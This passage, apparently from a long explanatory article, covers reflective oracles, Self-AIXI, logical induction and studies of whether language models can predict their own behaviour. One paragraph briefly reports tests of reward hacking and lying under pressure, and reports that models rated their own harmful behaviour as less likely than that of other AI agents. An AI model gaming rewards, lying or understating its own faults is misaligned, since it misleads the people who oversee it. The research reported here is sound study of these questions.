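As with other limit-computable predictors, an agent must stop the search at some point to act, and the table it then uses is computable. Another program can run the same search, look up the table's entry about itself, and contradict it. A true reflective oracle avoids this problem because programs receive only its individual answers and cannot calculate the probabilities behind them.

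### Players who can predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to build agents that choose between two actions, 0 and 1. If u₀ and u₁ are the expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above ½. If the payoffs are 0.4 and 0.7, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes action 1. The agent never has to simulate its opponents, which avoids the endless regress. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may randomise.

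In Matching Pennies, suppose the first player showed heads 60 per cent of the time. The second would do better with tails, so the oracle would make it always show tails. The first player would then always show tails too, which contradicts the 60 per cent. The only consistent solution is for both to show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents play a Nash equilibrium in any game of this kind, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

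The oracle therefore also coordinates the players. If two drivers only want to choose the same side of the road, the equilibria include both driving on the left and both driving on the right. Drivers who share an oracle will be in the same equilibrium without learning anything about each other's habits. Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

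With this assumption, Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem for the class of all strategies that a program with oracle access can carry out, which includes every computable strategy. They construct a weighted mixture of the whole class that is itself in the class, using Kleene's theorem to give the program its own description. A player who uses this mixture to predict opponents has a best response that is also in the class, so the opponents' beliefs allow for it. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, in a known repeated game such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

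John Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies can meet a set of natural conditions in many repeated games. One condition is that for every randomised strategy, the class must contain a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomised one would make with at least some fixed probability. The new class violates this condition because one of its strategies goes through a list of all programs, and in round t it queries the oracle for what program t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one makes a move in at least one round that the list-based strategy would never make.

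Players who don't know the rules of the game may stop exploring too early because they wrongly believe an untried action is dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1. With a suitable oracle these strategies are limit-computable, so the result still does not give players a procedure they could use by a deadline.

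### An agent uncertain about its own policy

An agent can also use the oracle to predict itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, uses a form of Solomonoff induction to predict its environment and plans the best possible sequence of future actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, *Self-AIXI*, which plans only its next action and predicts its later ones from its past behaviour, as it would predict anything else.

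Let ξ be the agent's prediction of its environment and ζ its prediction of its own later actions. After the history h, Self-AIXI chooses the action a that maximises

V(h, a; ξ, ζ)

which is the total reward it expects if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. A chess program of this kind would judge a move by how well it expects to play afterwards, instead of assuming perfect play.

For ζ to become accurate, the agent's actual policy must be among the policies it considers possible. But that policy depends on ζ, which combines all those policies. Catt and colleagues assumed that the actual policy was included, without giving a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues give such a class, again the policies that programs with a reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains both a suitable ζ and a Self-AIXI policy based on that ζ. The agent's beliefs about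 itself therefore contain a grain of truth, and its predictions of its own actions improve with experience.

Accurate self-prediction does not make the agent's choices good. The agent might wrongly expect to play badly after an unusual opening, so avoid it and never discover the mistake. Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, but their argument requires a condition that excludes such cases. Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition.

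### Reflective universal inductors

In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues suggested giving Solomonoff's predictor a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses would then be all programs that can call the oracle, and the predictor could itself be such a program. Such a predictor, called a *reflective universal inductor*, can have hypotheses about worlds that contain it.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build agents on this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Self-AIXI predicts its environment and its own actions separately, whereas each of the new agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Simpler universes get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. Meulemans and colleagues show that with reflective oracles these agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, so their predictions of one another are consistent even when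 each takes the others' predictions into account.

Since a single hypothesis covers the agent and everything else in its universe, the agent's own choice can be evidence about other agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the descriptions of similar agents can share much of their code. The agent therefore expects some similarity from the start.

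This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that is 90 per cent sure its copy will make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it treated the copy's choice as fixed, it would defect, because defecting pays more whatever the copy does.

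Philosophers disagree about which way of choosing is rational, and consistent self-prediction does not resolve the disagreement. The agents described by Fallenstein and colleagues also have consistent beliefs, but they would defect because they compare actions only by their effects.

### Logical induction

A program can have probabilistic beliefs about itself that become consistent over time, although no program can be a reflective oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities.

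The algorithm is meant for uncertainty that comes from a lack of time to calculate. We can write a program that finds the 87,653rd digit of π, but until it has run, we may not know whether the digit is odd. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is odd, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is odd, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be certain of this before running the program.

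Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of ½. The algorithm sets new prices every day, while a separate theorem prover gradually publishes proofs. Traders are strategies for buying and selling shares that a program can compute on day n in time polynomial in n.

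A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across all outcomes that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. For example, suppose the price of "the n-th digit of π is 7" stayed at 20 cents. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient method can predict them, a trader could sell these shares at an average profit of 10 cents each. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents.

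The same reasoning applies to halting. If an efficient program lists an endless series of programs that all halt, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the n-th program halting approaches 1 as n grows, even if the programs take far too long to run. If the programs all run forever but nobody can prove it, the probability it assigns to the n-th one halting within any given computable time limit approaches 0. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the inductor may be wrong about any particular program for a long time.

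### Prices that refer to themselves

For each day n, let χₙ be the statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Traders should buy χₙ if its price that day is below 80 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that as n grows, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents, eventually so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether it is slightly above or below.

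This outcome resembles the reflective oracle's answer to M, but the prices involve no randomness. Someone with enough time can calculate the price exactly and see whether χₙ is true. The inductor still gives χₙ a probability of about 80 per cent on day n.

A stable price exists because the traders' strategies must be continuous, so a small change in price can cause only a small change in what they buy or sell. A trader that switches from buying to selling around 80 cents must do so gradually, buying less and less as the price rises until it buys nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees prices at which a given trader cannot expect to gain.

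The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, limiting the budget of each. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The total gain over all days is then less than

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar

so the large trader cannot exploit the market. If any single trader could, the large trader would too, so none can.

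A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs. For any efficiently listed series of statements, its current probabilities approach its own expectation of what they will be on a chosen later day. It therefore doesn't go on expecting to raise its estimates later without raising them now. If φ is one of the statements, then roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Therefore, if someone asks the inductor how likely φ is, assuming that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ, its answer will eventually be about 95 per cent or more.

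The theorem allows for exceptions when a statement refers to the future belief itself. Let φ be the statement that φ's later probability will be below ½. Given that the later probability will be exactly ½, the inductor assigns φ a probability near 0. Given only that it will be very close to ½, the inductor assigns φ a probability of about ½. The exact statement of the theorem therefore uses a gradual cutoff at p.

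### No useful time bounds

A user cannot tell from these guarantees when to rely on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable statement φ and every ε > 0, a day after which φ's probability stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would let us decide, for any statement, whether it is provable, which no algorithm can do. We would search for a proof of φ while also checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether φ's probability was ever at or below 1 − ε after the day the function gives. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If not, its probability settles below 1, so the second search succeeds.

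A sequence of prices can also contain any finite number of mistakes and still meet the definition. If we set every price to zero on day 23, the sequence is still a logical inductor. The algorithm is therefore computable, unlike a reflective oracle, but a user has no guarantee about the answer on any particular day. The search for prices is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use.

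### Trained systems

The results on reflective oracles and logical inductors are theorems about ideal reasoners, and none of them applies directly to a network trained by gradient descent. Such a network has no reflective oracle, and no finite record of its probabilities can establish whether it meets the definition of a logical inductor.

Meulemans and colleagues make the closest connection to current systems by discussing what their theory implies for agents based on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. They consider their ideal agents a useful theoretical model of these agents because both predict actions and observations together. But this similarity doesn't show that a foundation model's beliefs about itself contain a grain of truth.

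A language model can still face a simple version of the fixed-point problem. Suppose a user asks it for the probability that it will answer "yes" to the next question. It states q, then answers "yes" with probability g(q). The forecast is correct if g(q) = q. If g is continuous, at least one value of q always satisfies this, although the model might need many decimal places to state it. But if the model reliably answers "yes" after any forecast below 50 per cent and "no" after any other, g jumps from 1 to 0 and no forecast is correct. Unlike the reflective oracle, the model has no rule that makes it randomise at the jump.

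## How well do trained language models predict their own behaviour?

In most experiments on self-prediction, researchers ask a language model how it would respond to a prompt, and in a separate conversation they give it the prompt and record what it does. Separating the conversations prevents the model's prediction from influencing its response.

### Training models to predict themselves

Much of this work builds on *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). In a typical experiment, the model had to predict the second character of the response it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. If it would respond "cat", the correct answer was "a". Asking for a property of the response prevented the model from simply continuing the list. The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

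The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 questions like this, using its own recorded behaviour as the correct answers. They trained on six kinds of prompt and tested on six others, asking about the same properties in both. As a baseline, they calculated the score from always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. For example, if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80 per cent of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80 per cent.

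Before training, the models did only about as well as this baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To check whether any model could have learned the same facts from the same examples, Binder and colleagues also trained models on each other's behaviour:

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
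| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap with Llama's predictions of itself. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

Training also improved the models' predictions of their own answer probabilities, although the examples contained only each model's most likely answer. For the second character in animal lists, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3.

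Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first work out that it would say "Fuji" and then extract the "u". It has to do both in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it must work out "Fuji" early enough to leave layers for extracting the "u".

This would explain why the models couldn't predict properties of longer responses, such as the length of an answer, the main character's name in a story, or whether a film review would be positive. Writing a story takes one pass per token, and a model that forecasts without written reasoning has too few passes to simulate them all. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of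 the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

The diagonal theorems, including Lloyd's, are about forecasters that must be right about every program, or about programs that react to forecasts. Binder's tests measure average accuracy on short outputs from a model that never sees the forecast. A perfect score would not contradict the theorems, since running a copy of the model and reading off the second character gives a nearly perfect one. The theorems don't explain the failures either. For example, a model that only writes positive reviews could predict that its next review will be positive without simulating it.

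### Predicting oneself or predicting similar models

A model might predict itself well only because it predicts similar models well. The texts that shape a model's responses also shape its predictions of typical responses. A very similar model trained on the same texts would make much the same predictions, and might predict the first model just as well. Binder's comparison cannot rule this out because Llama and GPT-4o are not that similar.

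Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training. They used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one is grammatical. The direct measure of a model's preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to producing the sentence. For the indirect measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable.

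Song and colleagues found no evidence that models have special access to their own probabilities. With such access, a model's answers should match its own directly measured preferences better than those of a nearly identical model. Instead, the more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's preferences, and comparing a model with itself gave no extra benefit. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, had the same result. The correlations in the first experiment were all weak, never above 0.25, so the models showed little self-knowledge of any kind.

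Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't show that similarity explains Binder's. Another of Binder's experiments comes closer to comparing two nearly identical models. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict itself, then changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. This suggests that the predictions depend on the current weights and not only on remembered examples. However, the extra training could have changed the model's general expectations along with its behaviour.

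More recent comparisons have also given mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models do, even when the other models are stronger. But the other models came from different families, so similarity between the explaining model and the explained model could account for this advantage too.

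Some apparent self-knowledge comes from clues in the text that other models can also use. Researchers had reported that a language model can identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with guesses by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the other models did as well. A model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature, which suggests that it relied on the wording of the request.

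### Detecting an artificial thought

Researchers can test more directly whether a model has access to its internal states by changing those states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with *concept injection*, which adds the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity. The pattern for text in capital letters, for example, is the model's activity on such text minus its activity on ordinary text. Lindsey told several Claude models that someone might inject a thought, added patterns like this to their activity, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought.

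Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. They reported it before writing anything that could have revealed it, so they could not have inferred it from their own output. Lindsey concludes that these models have some awareness of their internal states, but stresses that it is unreliable and that failures are the norm. The experiment shows that an internal state can cause a report about it, but not that a model can forecast what it will do.

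Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, with no change to its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often classified these new trials as injections too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the new trials from injections. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

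Singh and colleagues also note that a model could get Binder's results by simulating its own response, without representing anything about its internal states. They don't count this as introspection in the strong sense. The distinction matters less for prediction, since a model that reliably simulates its own response can still forecast it.

### Predicting general tendencies

Developers care more about how a model tends to behave than about the second character of its next response. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine language models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, which covered topics such as reward hacking and lying under pressure. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. In one set, the models predicted, for each of many subjects, how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted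 0 per cent for every subject.

The scores are correlations between predicted and measured rates:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
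| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27), so they contained hardly any information specific to that model. Similarity between the models does not explain this, because in some of the tests most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. From a description, models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The newest and largest models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

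Strong models can fail to predict their own behaviour even in single cases. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked, both models predicted that the addition would not change their answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent chance that it would use one of Python's built-in functions in a certain program, but it did so in only one of five attempts.

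Zeng and colleagues improved models' predictions of their own behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. But a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could. In a comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models did have an advantage when predicting themselves.

Training on more natural examples also helps. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real user conversations for unexpected behaviour and tested what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour also made better predictions on new kinds of prompt. The researchers do not claim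 that the improvement comes from introspection.

### Reporting learned preferences

A model can't use its expectations about AI in general to predict its own behaviour if that behaviour follows a rule that nobody could guess. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character gave random weights to five features of a product, such as a washing machine's noise and price, and the training data never stated these weights. The researchers then asked the model how much each feature mattered and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

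The model learned to make the intended choices before it could report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a question about preferences. Over the same period, the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this shift allowed the parts of the network that produce reports to use the information. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their preferences accurately.

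They also measured which parts of a network contribute to its choices and which to its reports. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This measure might one day help identify trustworthy reports without checking their content. However, all the accurate models in this test were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions may have contributed to the gap.

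Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that models trained directly on self-reports rely on signals that merely correlate with the internal state in question, so correct reports can become wrong when the correlation no longer holds. When the researchers altered the internal state during training and taught the model to report the altered value, its reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

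### Training that changes the behaviour it describes

Blandfort and Pawar also applied Binder's kind of training to four newer models. The table compares how well the models predicted single responses with how well they predicted their general tendencies from a description.

| Model | Always guessing the commonest answer | Single responses, before and after training | Tendencies (correlation), before and after training |
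|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to read off its next response because the network computes that response in the same pass. In their account, a model's tendency across many situations follows from its weights, but no single pass represents it. They have not tested this hypothesis.

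They then trained models on records of the models' own tendencies, which improved some forecasts but also changed the tendencies. One measured tendency changed about five times as much in Llama-3.3-70B as in Gemma-4-31B, so the trained Llama partly described its behaviour before training. Developers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that would change the behaviour again. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, however, updating the correct answers during training made no significant difference.

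This is a fixed-point problem, as it is for a model that reads its own forecast, but here the forecast affects behaviour through the weights. Unlike the program contrary, the training doesn't push behaviour away from the forecast, so repeated rounds could bring the two together if each round changed the behaviour less than the one before.
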